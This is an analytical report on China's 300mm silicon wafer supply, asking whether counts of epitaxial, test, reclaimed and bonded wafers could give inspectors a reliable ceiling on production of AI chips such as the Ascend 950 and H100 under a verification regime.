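NSIG probably makes enough epitaxial 300mm wafers to supply all of China's leading-edge lines, if the wafers are good enough. These wafers, which go mainly into logic and power chips, brought in about 900 million yuan in 2025. At Eswin's average price, that revenue would equal about 230,000 wafers a month. The real number is lower, since epitaxial wafers cost more than polished ones and some of these were test wafers. But China's leading-edge lines start only 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, according to the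 available estimates. SMIC most likely uses a mixture of NSIG's wafers and imported ones, though this is an inference from NSIG's claims and neither company has confirmed it.

Even if SMIC now prefers foreign wafers, it might manage without them, since a state making AI chips in secret could accept a lower yield. If switching to Chinese wafers cut SMIC's yield on the Ascend 950 from 30% to 20%, a million of these chips would take 70,000 wafers instead of 47,000. The extra 23,000 wafers would be a considerable increase, but Eswin alone makes more than that in a day. Inspectors should therefore not rely on a ceiling that counts only imported wafers, even for the most advanced chips.

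Dependence on imports would also be of limited help to inspectors. China's leading-edge lines would need only about 2 to 3% of the roughly 1.3 million 300mm wafers the country imports each month. A fab that bought foreign wafers for older chips could pass a few thousand of them to an advanced line, and the supplier's records would show an ordinary sale to a regular customer. Inspectors with only sales records could notice the diversion only if they could tell from the wafer's specification what kind of chip the buyer meant to make.

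## Whether wafer specifications reveal the chip to be made

When a fab orders wafers, it sends the supplier a specification listing the properties they must have. If only some wafers were good enough for leading-edge logic, inspectors could count those and ignore the rest, and an order for a few thousand wafers would be much easier to notice. However, the ceiling stays valid only if nobody could use the ignored wafers to make AI processors, whatever fabs normally use them for.

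### What a fab specifies

The most basic choice is between a polished and an epitaxial surface. Logic makers have long preferred epitaxial wafers, partly because they reduce soft errors, in which stray radiation flips a stored bit, and latch-up, in which an unintended current path opens between neighbouring transistors and can short-circuit the chip. These wafers traditionally have a lightly doped epitaxial layer on a heavily doped base that drains away stray current.

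Doping sets the wafer's resistivity, or how strongly it resists an electric current. Boron makes silicon p-type and phosphorus makes it n-type. The fab later adds more dopants to form the transistors, in doses based on the level already in the wafer. The common lightly boron-doped wafer has a resistivity of roughly 10 ohm-centimetres. Heavily doped wafers contain thousands of times as much dopant. Eswin has developed five main kinds of 300mm wafer for making chips, and their doping corresponds quite closely to the type of chip.

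| Surface | Doping of the wafer | Main uses, according to Eswin |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | light, boron | DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage) |
| Polished | light, phosphorus | IGBTs, switches for high-power equipment |
| Epitaxial | light, boron | processors and other logic, some memory, display drivers |
| Epitaxial | heavy, boron | image sensors |
| Epitaxial | heavy, phosphorus | power MOSFETs, another kind of power switch |

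Oxygen content also varies by use. IGBTs need little oxygen, while image sensors need enough to form the clusters that trap stray metals. Crystal voids matter most on polished wafers, where they reach the surface as tiny pits. Inspection machines in the fab can misclassify the pits as dirt, so DRAM makers increasingly want wafers without them. The supplier can grow the crystal more carefully, or heat the finished wafers in argon to remove the voids near the surface.

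Several properties describe the shape of the surface. Site flatness is the height difference between the highest and lowest points in a small area, after subtracting any overall tilt. Suppliers measure it over areas of 26 by 8 mm, roughly what a lithography machine exposes at one moment, because a bump puts part of the pattern out of focus. Nanotopography is the height variation across about 2 mm. When the fab later polishes a film flat, this variation leaves the film too thin over the high spots. Edge roll-off is the droop in the last few millimetres, which spoils dies near the rim. SEMI's standards M67 and M68 describe how to measure edge roll-off, and SEMI's *Silicon Wafer TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2025) list both for renewal. The standards don't set a limit, so the buyer and the supplier still have to agree on one.

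The specification also limits contamination. A particle can block part of a pattern or break a line, so the fab sets a maximum number of particles above a given size. Metals such as iron can make transistors leak current. But fabs wash wafers before sensitive steps, so they can accept more metal on a new wafer than the transistors could tolerate.

### Limits for old and new chips

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Front End Processes* (2007) forecast the limits on wafer properties that chipmakers would need up to 2022. Each limit was set so that the property alone would ruin no more than 1% of the dies. The flatness limit is roughly equal to the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one fine line on the chip to the next, and the nanotopography limit is about a quarter of the half-pitch.

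| Half-pitch | Year expected | Site flatness | Nanotopography | Particles per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 2007 | 65 nm | 16 nm | 0.32 of 65 nm or larger |
| 45 nm | 2010 | 45 nm | 11 nm | 0.15 of 65 nm or larger |
| 32 nm | 2013 | 32 nm | 8 nm | 0.16 of 45 nm or larger |
| 20 nm | 2017 | 20 nm | 5 nm | 0.16 of 32 nm or larger |
| 11 nm | 2022 | 11 nm | 3 nm | 0.16 of 16 nm or larger |

The number in a process's name doesn't match its half-pitch. A 7-nanometre logic process has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, and an older 28-nanometre process has a half-pitch of about 45 nanometres. By the roadmap's rule, wafers for 7-nanometre chips should be more than twice as flat as wafers for 28-nanometre chips.

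These are forecasts, not contract terms. The same table includes a forecast that fabs would switch to 450mm wafers in 2012, which never happened. The roadmap's 2011 edition, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) keeps online, adds that EUV lithography might not need wafers as flat as forecast. Buyers with similar processes have also set different flatness limits. Around 2005, one group of chipmakers stayed close to the roadmap's rule, while another accepted limits about 40% looser. With that difference, a buyer using the looser limits to print 23 nm lines would order the same wafer as a buyer using the stricter limits to print 32 nm lines.

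The limits in the table apply equally to DRAM and processors, which is a bigger problem for inspectors. A flatness limit can help to separate advanced chips from old ones, but not advanced memory from advanced logic. The roadmap has no limits for 3D NAND, which went on sale in 2013. Makers of 3D NAND gain capacity mainly by stacking cells instead of shrinking them, so they can probably accept wafers that are less flat than those used for the most advanced logic.

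The roadmap does set different limits for crystal defects in epitaxial wafers. For defects larger than a micrometre, it assumes that any die containing one fails:

share of dies without a defect = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Keeping 99% of dies free of defects requires D to be at most 0.003 for the 310 mm² processor the roadmap assumed in 2007, or about two defects per wafer. For the roadmap's 93 mm² DRAM chip, the limit is 0.011, or about eight per wafer. The processor's limit is stricter only because the processor is larger. For an H100 die, the limit would be 0.0012, or less than one defect per wafer.

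### How many wafers are epitaxial

Surface type is a more promising filter than flatness, which can't separate logic from memory. According to NSIG, its 300mm polished wafers go mainly into memory chips and its epitaxial ones mainly into logic and power devices. SEMI describes the same division in the world market, attributing the growth in 2025 shipments to epitaxial wafers for advanced logic and polished wafers for high-bandwidth memory.

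Epitaxial wafers brought in 37% of NSIG's 300mm revenue in 2025, but they cost more than polished ones, so their share of the wafers sold must be smaller. NSIG doesn't publish that share, but it can be calculated from changes in price, revenue and total wafers sold. In 2025, NSIG's average price fell by 10.4% for polished wafers and 3.0% for epitaxial ones. Given its revenue growth for each type, it sold about 29% more polished wafers and 16% more epitaxial ones than in 2024. The total number of 300mm wafers it sold grew by 26%, so just under a quarter of them must have been epitaxial in 2024, and about 22% in 2025.

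The original plan for 中欣晶圆's Hangzhou line had a similar share, 25%. Both companies are Chinese, though, and the share may be higher at suppliers that sell more to TSMC and other advanced logic makers. A reasonable range for China's fabs is a fifth to a third. At full capacity, they would then use 38.5 million wafers a year, of which 7.7 to 12.8 million would be epitaxial.

Many of those wafers would still not be for logic. MarketPublishers' market report *Global Semiconductor Silicon Epitaxial Wafer Market Growth 2024-2030* estimates that logic and microprocessors take just over 45% of epitaxial wafers of all sizes, and that just over 60% of epitaxial wafers are 300mm. Even if every logic wafer were 300mm, logic would account for only about three-quarters of 300mm epitaxial wafers. The report's figures are hard to check, but suppliers do sell these wafers for many purposes. Okmetic, NSIG's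 Finnish subsidiary, sells them for logic, memory, power chips, imaging and advanced packaging, according to its product page *300 mm Epitaxial (EPI) silicon wafers*.

Total sales of epitaxial wafers are therefore a poor guide to how much logic is being made. In the third quarter of 2025, SEMI (2025) reported a weak recovery for epitaxial wafers in particular, even though shipments of 300mm wafers for advanced logic had grown that year. In July 2026, SEMI (2026) reported that demand from AI now extended beyond logic and memory to power devices and photonic chips, which handle light.

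Inspectors could narrow the count further if they could pick out wafers sold for the most advanced chips. SUMCO's leading-edge wafers made up about 20% of its 300mm revenue in late 2025, according to Alpha Spread's summary of an investor call. They probably made up a smaller share of the 300mm wafers it sold, since they cost more. In China the share would be smaller still, because leading-edge lines account for about 1% of the country's 300mm capacity.

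Suppliers distinguish between such grades. Eswin's April 2025 prospectus lists wafers for advanced logic, advanced DRAM and NAND with more than 200 layers as in volume production, while customers were still testing its wafers for the next generation of each. Inspectors could ask for the wafers' product codes. But a code records the chip the supplier had in mind, and the buyer can use the wafer for something else.

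### Logic on polished wafers

A violator's simplest way around an epitaxial filter is to buy polished wafers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2011 edition says the protection epitaxial wafers give against latch-up "may no longer be as critical", because chipmakers now separate transistors with trenches and have other ways of doping the silicon. It also says leading-edge chips commonly use polished wafers that suppliers have heated to remove surface voids. BCC Research, a market-research firm, lists logic among the uses of SUMCO's polished wafers and recommends SUMCO's heat-treated wafers for next-generation chips.

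Some makers of high-performance logic have used another alternative, silicon-on-insulator wafers, which have a thin silicon film on top of a buried layer of oxide. They made up only 0.6% of NSIG's 300mm revenue in 2025, so inspectors could include them all without much extra work.

Switching a mature process from epitaxial to polished wafers would take months of testing and might lower the yield. That would deter a company with competitors, but a state could do the testing in a declared fab before the agreement began. If inspectors counted only epitaxial wafers, their total would omit any polished wafers a fab used to make AI chips.

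### Adding an epitaxial layer afterwards

A state could also buy polished wafers and grow the epitaxial layer itself, as some of 中欣晶圆's customers do. Advanced logic fabs already use epitaxial reactors to grow small regions of silicon-germanium in their transistors. Those reactors may not be set up to cover a whole wafer with a thicker layer, but their operators would understand the process.

A violator would need very little equipment. Making a million H100-size dies a year at 60% yield takes 26,000 wafers, or three an hour. One reactor chamber could process that many if each wafer took 15 minutes and the chamber ran three-quarters of the time. Both figures are assumptions, but even if each wafer took an hour, four chambers would be enough.

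Polished wafers for advanced DRAM would be a good starting material for epitaxial wafers. They have few voids, and by the roadmap's rule they are as flat as wafers for logic with the same half-pitch. They also have the light boron doping that logic makers use. A memory fab could order them in large numbers without attracting attention and send a few thousand to an epitaxial reactor.

An epitaxial filter would also leave out the wafers for the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory, which are polished.

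### Ordering a better or worse grade than necessary

A buyer can also undermine the filter by ordering better wafers than its declared chips need. Suppose wafers good enough for leading-edge logic cost $50 more each than ordinary ones. Buying them for an average-sized Chinese fab, which uses 550,000 wafers a year, would add about $28 million to its annual costs. Its managers could say they wanted a higher yield, a claim that would be hard to disprove. Some of the wafers could then go to an advanced production line, and the fab's total purchases would look normal.

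If inspectors counted every high-grade wafer, the ceiling would still be valid because the total would include the better wafers. But the total would grow, and the filter would lose its advantage. Ordering the better grade for every fab in China would cost about $1.9 billion a year on the same assumption. A violator would only need to order it for one or two large fabs to conceal the violation.

Buying a worse grade is more dangerous, because those wafers would be missing from the filtered count. Suppose a fab makes H100-size dies on epitaxial wafers that meet only the limit for DRAM, which varies between 0.011 and 0.017 large defects per square centimetre. By the roadmap's formula, these defects would ruin 9 to 13% of the dies. A fab that otherwise had a 60% yield would need 28,000 to 30,000 wafers for a million working dies, instead of 26,000. The fab might lose more dies to poor flatness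 or smaller defects, but the extra wafers would cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars for each 10% of yield lost.

A fab that orders wafers to a looser specification might still get some that are good enough for advanced chips, because a specification sets the worst value the buyer will accept and most wafers are better than that. According to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, properties such as flatness usually follow a skewed distribution, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. Suppose half the wafers made for a 45 nm flatness limit are flatter than 22 nm, and one in a hundred misses the limit. If their flatness follows the lognormal curve the roadmap describes, 38% of them would also meet the 20 nm limit for 7-nanometre logic. A fab with the right measuring machine could pick those out and use the rest for older chips.

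Inspectors could respond by measuring the wafers themselves, but they would then have to count many wafers sold for older chips, so the filter would remove far fewer wafers than one based on product codes.

### How much the filter can safely remove

Doping is a safer basis for excluding wafers from the count, because a fab can't wash or polish it away. A 7-nanometre process designed for lightly boron-doped silicon would not work on a wafer heavily doped with phosphorus without major changes. Inspectors could therefore probably ignore the phosphorus-doped wafers sold for power chips, if they tested samples to confirm the doping.

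Wafers for image sensors are less safe to leave out of the count. They have an epitaxial layer on a heavily boron-doped base, the same basic structure that logic makers traditionally used to guard against latch-up. A logic fab might have to adjust its process to use them, but the material would be suitable.

Eswin estimates that wafers for memory and logic make up about 75% of the 300mm market. Counting only these would reduce China's total from 38.5 million wafers to about 29 million. Including image-sensor wafers as well would make the reduction smaller.

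| Wafers counted | Number a year in China | Share needed for one million H100-size dies | Whether the ceiling stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300mm wafers | 38.5 million | 0.05–0.07% | yes, if the count is complete |
| All except phosphorus-doped wafers for power chips | 29–38.5 million | 0.05–0.09% | probably |
| Epitaxial wafers only | 7.7–12.8 million | 0.16–0.34% | no, a fab can use polished wafers or add the layer |
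| Wafers for leading-edge logic only | 240,000–540,000 | 4–11% | no, a fab can use other grades |

The filters that would make a diversion noticeable are also the easiest to evade. A filter that excludes phosphorus-doped wafers is hard to evade, but it barely changes the limit on how many chips a state could be making.

The specifications could still help inspectors decide where to look. If a company declares only 28-nanometre production but orders wafers with a 20 nm flatness limit, inspectors can ask which machines will use the wafers and check the production records. They could also look for polished wafers going to a site that has epitaxial reactors but declares no epitaxial output. Many of these cases would have innocent explanations, such as a fab preparing for a new process. A violator who knew which orders attracted questions would buy ordinary memory-grade wafers instead.

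A count of epitaxial wafers could support a true ceiling on logic chip production only if inspectors also controlled every reactor able to add an epitaxial layer and knew that nobody was making logic chips on polished wafers. Those reactors would include ones inside fabs, so inspectors would need access to the same buildings where they could count wafer starts directly. The count would be little help with an undeclared fab, because inspectors would not know about its reactors.

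## Test wafers, dummy wafers and reclaimed wafers

Inspectors could also try to lower the ceiling by deducting the many wafers that fabs run through their machines without ever making chips on them. This would remove far more from the total than excluding wafers for power chips, but it is safe only if the deducted wafers never carry chips.

### What the wafers do

Technicians use monitor wafers to check what a machine is doing. To check for dirt, they inspect a bare wafer, run it through one machine and inspect it again. Any new defects must have come from that machine, as Semiconductor Digest explains. To check a film's thickness, they can put a bare wafer in with a batch of product wafers and measure the film on it afterwards.

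A dummy wafer fills an empty slot. A vertical furnace heats a stack of a hundred or more wafers at once, and temperature and gas flow differ at the ends of the stack and next to any gap. Operators put dummies in those places so that all the product wafers receive the same treatment.

A test wafer shows whether a machine is ready for production. After cleaning the inside of an etching machine, for example, technicians etch a few test wafers and measure how much material came off. They resume processing product wafers only if the result is within limits. Fabs also use test wafers to develop new processes, according to Okmetic's *300 mm test and monitor silicon wafers*. The industry uses these names loosely, and "test wafer" often covers monitor and dummy wafers too.

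One wafer can do several of these jobs in turn. A fab may use a clean new wafer to look for particles, then downgrade it to less demanding work, and finally put it in a furnace as a dummy. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), an article from a manufacturing programme run for chipmakers, reported that fabs tracked their product wafers closely but moved the others by hand, with "only minimal tracking". Fabs may have improved this in the 18 years since, but an inspector should still expect worse records for test wafers than for product wafers.

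### How many a fab uses

The clearest ratios come from Phoenix Silicon International, a Taiwanese company that reclaims used wafers. Phoenix told investors in June 2025 that a chipmaker uses about 2.7 reclaimed wafers for every 2-nanometre wafer it makes, and two for every 3-nanometre wafer (Taipei Times, 2025). In January 2025, Phoenix had put the ratio at "more than two" for both 3- and 5-nanometre wafers (Taipei Times, 2025). The Taiwanese investment magazine 萬寶週刊 expects the ratio to reach three.

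Phoenix benefits if investors believe these numbers, though it has also spent heavily on new capacity because it expects demand to grow. The ratios count a wafer each time it is used, and the same wafer can be reused many times, so a fab needs far fewer new test wafers than the ratios suggest.

Older fabs seem to use much less. The world market for reclaimed 300mm wafers was worth $595 million in 2025, according to LP Information's *Global 12-inch Reclaimed Wafer Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026). The price per wafer can be estimated from Phoenix's revenue, which was NT$2.73 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *昇陽半上半年每股純益3.32元 加速擴產*. Reclaim made up 80 to 85% of its revenue in 2024. If that share has not changed and Phoenix ran at its end-2025 capacity of 850,000 wafers a month, it received about $15 per wafer.

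At that price, $595 million would pay for about 40 million reclaimed wafers a year, or 3.3 million a month. Wafer makers can produce about 9 million new 300mm wafers a month, so the world average would be a little over one reclaimed wafer for every three new ones. This estimate is crude, but it would have to be too low by a factor of five to match Phoenix's figure for 3-nanometre production. Older fabs must either use far fewer reclaimed wafers or reclaim more of their own, which market figures would not include.

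A new fab runs only test wafers at first, because its staff have to qualify every machine before production starts, so its ratio of test to product wafers has no upper limit. For this reason, RS Technologies, Phoenix's main Japanese rival, sees the construction of several fabs at once as a significant opportunity, according to TrendForce.

### The share of new wafers sold for testing

Inspectors who add up sales of new wafers need to know what share suppliers sell as test wafers. NSIG (沪硅产业) said in its July 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange that it plans to raise prime wafers to 80–85% of its 300mm unit sales within one to two years. Prime wafers therefore probably make up less than 80% now, which would mean NSIG sells at least one test wafer for every four prime ones.

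NSIG's mix may not match what fabs use overall, because a supplier that is still winning customers sells them test wafers first. Its recent growth doesn't show whether the share of prime wafers is rising. TrendForce reports that NSIG shipped over 90% more 300mm wafers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while revenue from them rose over 60%. The average price must have fallen by roughly 16%, which could reflect lower prices for the same wafers, a larger share of cheap test wafers, or both.

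Worldwide sales point to a similar share. MarketPublishers' *Global Test Wafers Market Growth 2026-2032* values the test wafer market at $1.82 billion in 2025. That is about 14% of all wafer sales that year, which 沪硅产业 puts at $12.7 billion and TechInsights at $13.4 billion. Test wafers are cheaper than prime wafers. If they cost half as much, they would make up about a quarter of the wafers sold. The share would be lower if the $1.82 billion includes reclaimed wafers.

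A reasonable working estimate is that test wafers make up a fifth of all new wafers. At that share, if China's fabs started 38.5 million product wafers a year, they would also buy about 9.6 million new test wafers. That is more than 350 times the 26,000 wafers needed to make a million H100-size dies at 60% yield.

### How a used wafer becomes usable again

Reclaimers first sort used wafers by the films on them, their thickness and the metals they may have picked up. Chemical baths then strip off the films. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves silicon oxide, for instance, and hot phosphoric acid removes silicon nitride. If a pattern or film remains, the reclaimer grinds the surface or etches away some of the silicon underneath. The last steps are polishing, cleaning and inspection, as for a new wafer.

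Each reclaim cycle makes the wafer thinner. Polishing after a chemical strip removes a few micrometres, while grinding can remove tens. Reclaimers can repeat the process until the wafer is too thin for customers, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Wafer Reclaiming Service Market 2026 by Company, Regions, Type and Application*. A profile of RS Technologies by the company-research site ENVALITH puts the limit at 10 to 20 cycles.

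If a fab accepted wafers up to 100 micrometres thinner than new ones, a wafer could last 10 to 20 reclaim cycles only if each cycle removed no more than 5 to 10 micrometres on average, so a wafer that lasts that long can rarely have needed grinding. Thickness is also a poor way to identify wafers reclaimed only once or twice, because new wafers vary by up to about 20 micrometres either way.

Copper is a particular problem. Modern chips use it for wiring, so many test wafers pick it up. Copper atoms move quickly through hot silicon and can settle deep inside the wafer, where polishing doesn't reach. When a fab heats the wafer again, the copper can come back to the surface, make transistors leak current and contaminate the furnace and other wafers.

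Fabs and reclaimers therefore try to keep copper-exposed wafers separate from other wafers and return them only to machines that already handle copper. A state that wanted to make chips on reclaimed wafers would instead choose wafers from the early steps of production, before copper wiring is added.

### Who reclaims wafers

Phoenix's capacity to reclaim 300mm wafers grew from 390,000 a month in mid-2023, according to Taipei Times (2023), to 850,000 a month at the end of 2025, as its president told Taiwan's 自由財經. It aims for 1.2 million a month in 2026, according to Taipei Times (2025). Another plant, with capacity for 600,000 a month, should open at the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *昇陽半業務雙箭頭進擊 晶圓薄化業務轉型至 AI 應用*. About 70 to 75% of Phoenix's wafers go to fabs making chips of 5 nanometres or smaller.

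RS Technologies was the largest reclaimer until Phoenix overtook it in 2025. In 2022 RS estimated its share of the market for reclaimed 200mm and 300mm wafers at about 33%, according to FISCO (2022). It planned to reach more than 890,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, apparently across all sizes. A machine-written summary, FilingReader's *Rs Technologies reports 26% sales jump, eyes expansion* (2025), gives a target of over a million by 2027. ENVALITH puts RS's output from reclaim at 27.6 billion yen in 2025, up 18% on the year before. *Global Reclaim Wafer Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* lists Kinik, which like Phoenix is Taiwanese, among the main producers.

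Reclaim in China is harder to measure. FISCO (2020) reported that RS planned a plant in Dezhou, Shandong province, with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. That would be less than 2% of the wafers China's 300mm fabs can start each month. Chinese fabs may also reclaim wafers in-house, and inspectors would have to visit them to find out how many they reclaim.

### Whether chips could be made on them

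New test wafers are often close to prime quality. The article in Semiconductor Digest calls their quality "almost the same as production wafers". In UniversityWafer's *Are Test Grade Silicon Wafers Good for My Research?*, the supplier tells a customer that SEMI's definitions of test and prime grades differ only in polishing flaws, mainly scratches and particles, and that the wafers are chemically the same. But fabs can set their own looser limits on doping or crystal defects, so some test wafers will be worse.

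A "test" label may also be unreliable. The Chinese company SGRS makes both prime and test 300mm wafers, and RS Technologies buys the test wafers, according to Mynavi News' *RSテクノロジーズ、中国プライムウェハ事業を再編 8インチ/12インチ事業をGRITEK傘下に集約* (2026). Any plant that makes both could label boxes of prime wafers as test wafers. Inspectors would then deduct those wafers from the count, even though the buyer could use them to make chips.

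Evidence on reclaimed wafers is weaker, because much of it comes from companies that sell them. Pure Wafer (2026), an American reclaimer, offers "prime-grade" reclaimed wafers of up to 300 mm. Pure Wafer's *Company Overview* advertises precision below 19 nanometres, using inspection machines from KLA. That would be fine enough to find particles of 32 nanometres and larger, which the chip industry's old roadmap limited for 7-nanometre logic. But this doesn't show how many particles the wafers have, or that anyone has made advanced chips on them.

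MarketPublishers (2026) describes monitor and dummy wafers as ones that "could not qualify as prime wafers", and says that reclaimed wafers are used again to check equipment. A state making chips in secret would not have to follow this normal practice. Leading-edge fabs also need very good test wafers, because technicians can't spot a few new particles on a dirty one. *大啃2奈米與先進封裝大餅 飆350元直逼天價！昇陽半導體爆量強攻鎖漲停* (理財周刊, 2026) reports that reclaimed wafers must meet extremely strict limits on flatness, particles and contamination for 2-nanometre production. The best reclaimed wafers are therefore already in the fabs that make the most advanced chips.

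It is unclear how many of the chips would work. Fabs have little commercial reason to try it, because a new prime wafer costs less than $100 and carries dozens of processors worth far more. The roadmap's defect formula can at least show how many defects would make the wafers useless. The table starts from H100-size dies at 60% yield and adds fatal defects, which ruin any die they land on.

| Extra fatal defects per wafer | Yield | Wafers per million working dies |
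|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 26,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 30,000 |
| 50 | 34% | 47,000 |
| 100 | 19% | 84,000 |

Fifty fatal defects would be a lot for one wafer. The roadmap's limit for 7-nanometre logic is about 110 particles on a new wafer, and those are expected to ruin no more than 1% of dies. Fifty extra fatal defects would also reduce yield less for smaller dies, by about a quarter for a die the size of the Ascend 950's, compared with 44% for the H100's.

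The formula doesn't cover faults that affect the whole wafer, such as wrong doping, poor flatness or copper deep in the silicon, any of which could ruin every die. But a fab could measure its wafers first and use only the good ones, and it could grow an epitaxial layer over voids near the surface. Selected test wafers and clean reclaimed wafers could therefore probably be used to make advanced logic chips, at a yield that a commercial fab might reject but a government could accept. Inspectors have no evidence that would justify assuming a yield of zero.

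### What this does to the ceiling

Leaving new test wafers in the total only makes the ceiling on chip output too high. Deducting them is riskier, partly because fabs can use reclaimed wafers instead. Each reclaimed wafer used to fill a furnace slot or check a machine frees a new wafer to carry chips. If inspectors deduct the number of new test wafers they think a fab needs, and the fab uses fewer, the ceiling can end up too low.

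A fab can also make chips on a reclaimed wafer, but only once, because it then saws the wafer apart. If inspectors counted the wafer when it was new and never deducted it, their total already covers those chips, however many times the wafer was reclaimed. They undercount if they deducted it as a test wafer, or if it was in the country before the count began and they left it out of the opening stock. The opening stock should therefore include used wafers, both in fabs and at reclaimers.

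Sending wafers abroad for reclaim can cause the same error. Phoenix, for example, currently supplies its largest customer's American fab from Taiwan. Suppose a fab sends 100,000 used wafers abroad and gets 100,000 reclaimed ones back. If customs records list the first shipment as wafer exports but the second as a repair service, inspectors would subtract 100,000 wafers and add none back.

### A fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month

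A 2-nanometre fab that starts 50,000 product wafers a month and uses 2.7 reclaimed wafers for each one would need 135,000 reclaimed wafers a month. If a wafer survives 10 to 20 reclaim cycles, the fab has to buy one new test wafer for every 10 to 20 reclaimed wafers it uses.

| Wafers | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Product wafers started | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| Reclaimed wafers used | 135,000 | 1.62 million |
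| New test wafers bought | 6,750–13,500 | 81,000–162,000 |
| All new wafers bought | 56,750–63,500 | 681,000–762,000 |

New test wafers make up 12 to 21% of the fab's purchases, close to the 15 to 20% that NSIG's target would leave for them. The match may be partly coincidence, since most of NSIG's customers make older chips.

If inspectors deduct nothing, their ceiling for the year is 81,000 to 162,000 wafers above the number of product wafers the fab started. That ceiling is valid, but the extra wafers would be enough for three to six million H100-size dies at 60% yield.

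Suppose the fab says its wafers last 10 cycles, and inspectors deduct 162,000 new test wafers. If the wafers actually last 20 cycles, the fab needs only 81,000. It can make chips on the other 81,000, enough for about three million H100-size dies, and the inspectors' total will still match its declared production. A fab could also exaggerate how many reclaimed wafers it uses. If it declared 2.7 for each product wafer but used only two, it would free another 21,000 to 42,000 new wafers a year, depending on how long they last.

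The wafers already in circulation are another source. If each reclaimed wafer is reused every two months, about 270,000 are in use or being reclaimed at any time. A tenth of these would be enough for a million H100-size dies at 60% yield, or about 570,000 at the 34% yield in the table. The fab could replace them with 27,000 new test wafers, and the purchase would look like routine restocking. The ceiling would still hold if inspectors counted the new wafers, but it would be too low if they deducted them from the total.

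Inspectors could avoid most of these errors by deducting a test wafer only after they have seen it destroyed. In this example, 81,000 to 162,000 worn-out wafers a year would weigh roughly 9 to 18 tonnes. Inspectors would have to count the wafers while they were still whole, because if they only weighed the broken pieces, the fab could add scrap from elsewhere. They would also need to check the wafers against the fab's records, which is difficult if polishing has removed the serial marks.

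## Chips and packages that use more than one wafer

Test wafers never become part of a product, but a growing number of other wafers are used in production without adding to the number of chips. SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments to Remain Soft in 2024* (2024) lists several new uses that require additional wafers, including carriers, which are plain wafers that support another wafer while machines work on it, and interposers, which are slabs of silicon wiring that connect the dies mounted on them. Some memory makers also put the storage cells and their control circuits on separate wafers.

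| Product | Wafers it takes | What happens to the extra wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonded 3D NAND | one wafer of memory cells, one of control circuits | both stay in the chip |
| Logic with power wiring on the back | one wafer of transistors, one carrier | the carrier stays in the chip |
| AI processor on a silicon interposer | processor wafers, plus one interposer wafer for about 16 of the largest packages | the interposer stays in the package, temporary carriers come off |
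| High-bandwidth memory | wafers of memory dies and of base dies, with temporary carriers | the carriers come off and may be reusable |

### Storage chips made from two wafers

3D NAND, the memory in solid-state drives, needs control circuits as well as storage cells. Most makers have put both on the same wafer. YMTC, a Chinese company, makes them on two wafers and bonds the pair face to face, linking the circuits through billions of metal contacts, according to its *About Xtacking®*. TechInsights' *Brief View the YMTC Xtacking4.0 Technology* reports that YMTC has done this in every generation since its second. The control circuits don't need an advanced fab. YMTC made the ones for its 64-layer chips on an old 180-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-Based Yangtze Memory Starts 64-Layer NAND Production*.

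A chip made this way needs less than twice as much silicon, because the die shrinks when the control circuits no longer sit beside the cells. YMTC claims it shrinks by 25%, while the market-research firm Yole Group says more than 20%. At 25%, two bonded wafers hold as many chips as 1.33 conventional ones, so each chip takes 50% more silicon. At 20%, it takes 60% more. The increase is probably larger for makers that already place the control circuits underneath the cells, since they have less area to save.

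YMTC's rivals are also adopting wafer bonding. Japan's Kioxia had bonded NAND in volume production by July 2025, according to Chiang and Li's *Kioxia, YMTC jump ahead with wafer-bonded NAND in volume production*. TrendForce reports that SK hynix used a single wafer through its 321-layer generation but plans to bond two in the next, with full production in early 2027. Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents, and TrendForce expected it to start mass production in 2026, according to *Samsung Expedites Adoption of Hybrid Bonding through YMTC's Patent Authorization* (2025).

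Future chips may take more than two wafers. TrendForce's *Kioxia, SanDisk to Demonstrate QLC NAND Using Multi-Stacked Cell Architecture* (2026) describes a working prototype that uses three, two for memory cells and one for the control circuits. Samsung has presented a concept with four.

Inspectors therefore need to know whether a NAND fab counts a bonded pair as one wafer or two. A fab that reports 100,000 finished wafers a month might use 100,000 blanks or 200,000. The difference is 1.2 million wafers a year, enough for about 46 million H100-size dies at 60% yield. Weighing the finished wafers wouldn't show how many blanks the fab used, because it grinds away most of the memory wafer after bonding, so the pair weighs about as much as a single wafer.

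Taking a chip apart would show whether it uses more than one wafer. Choe, an analyst at TechInsights, did this with YMTC's 64-layer chip and found two dies, each with its own markings. Inspectors could do the same with chips bought on the open market.

### Logic with power wiring on the back

In most processors, all the wiring is above the transistors, where power and signal lines share limited space. Some new processes, such as Intel's 18A, move the power lines to the back of the wafer. To reach the transistors from behind, the fab has to remove nearly all the silicon underneath them, which leaves the wafer too flimsy to handle. The fab therefore first bonds a carrier wafer to the front, as TrendForce explains.

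In *A guide to Semi renaissance in 2026-30F*, a report by the brokerage Nomura, Teng, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this carrier as permanently attached and count two silicon wafers for each wafer of chips. They expect the technique to start spreading in 2027. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips don't use it, so for now it hardly affects a count of China's wafers.

### Interposers and memory stacks

An AI processor exchanges data with its memory over thousands of wires too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Packaging companies therefore mount the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, which carries these wires. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). An interposer can be larger than any processor die, but older fabs can print its wiring because it is coarser than a processor's.

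High-bandwidth memory is a stack of thin memory dies on top of a base die, which controls the stack and comes from a separate wafer. *HBM and Advanced Packaging Expected to Benefit Silicon Wafer* (Wang, 2024) reports that makers are moving from 12 memory dies per stack to 16. It also cites industry insiders who say that this memory takes 35 to 45% more area than ordinary memory of the same capacity and has a 20 to 30% lower yield. Together, those figures mean that high-bandwidth memory needs 1.7 to 2.1 times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory.

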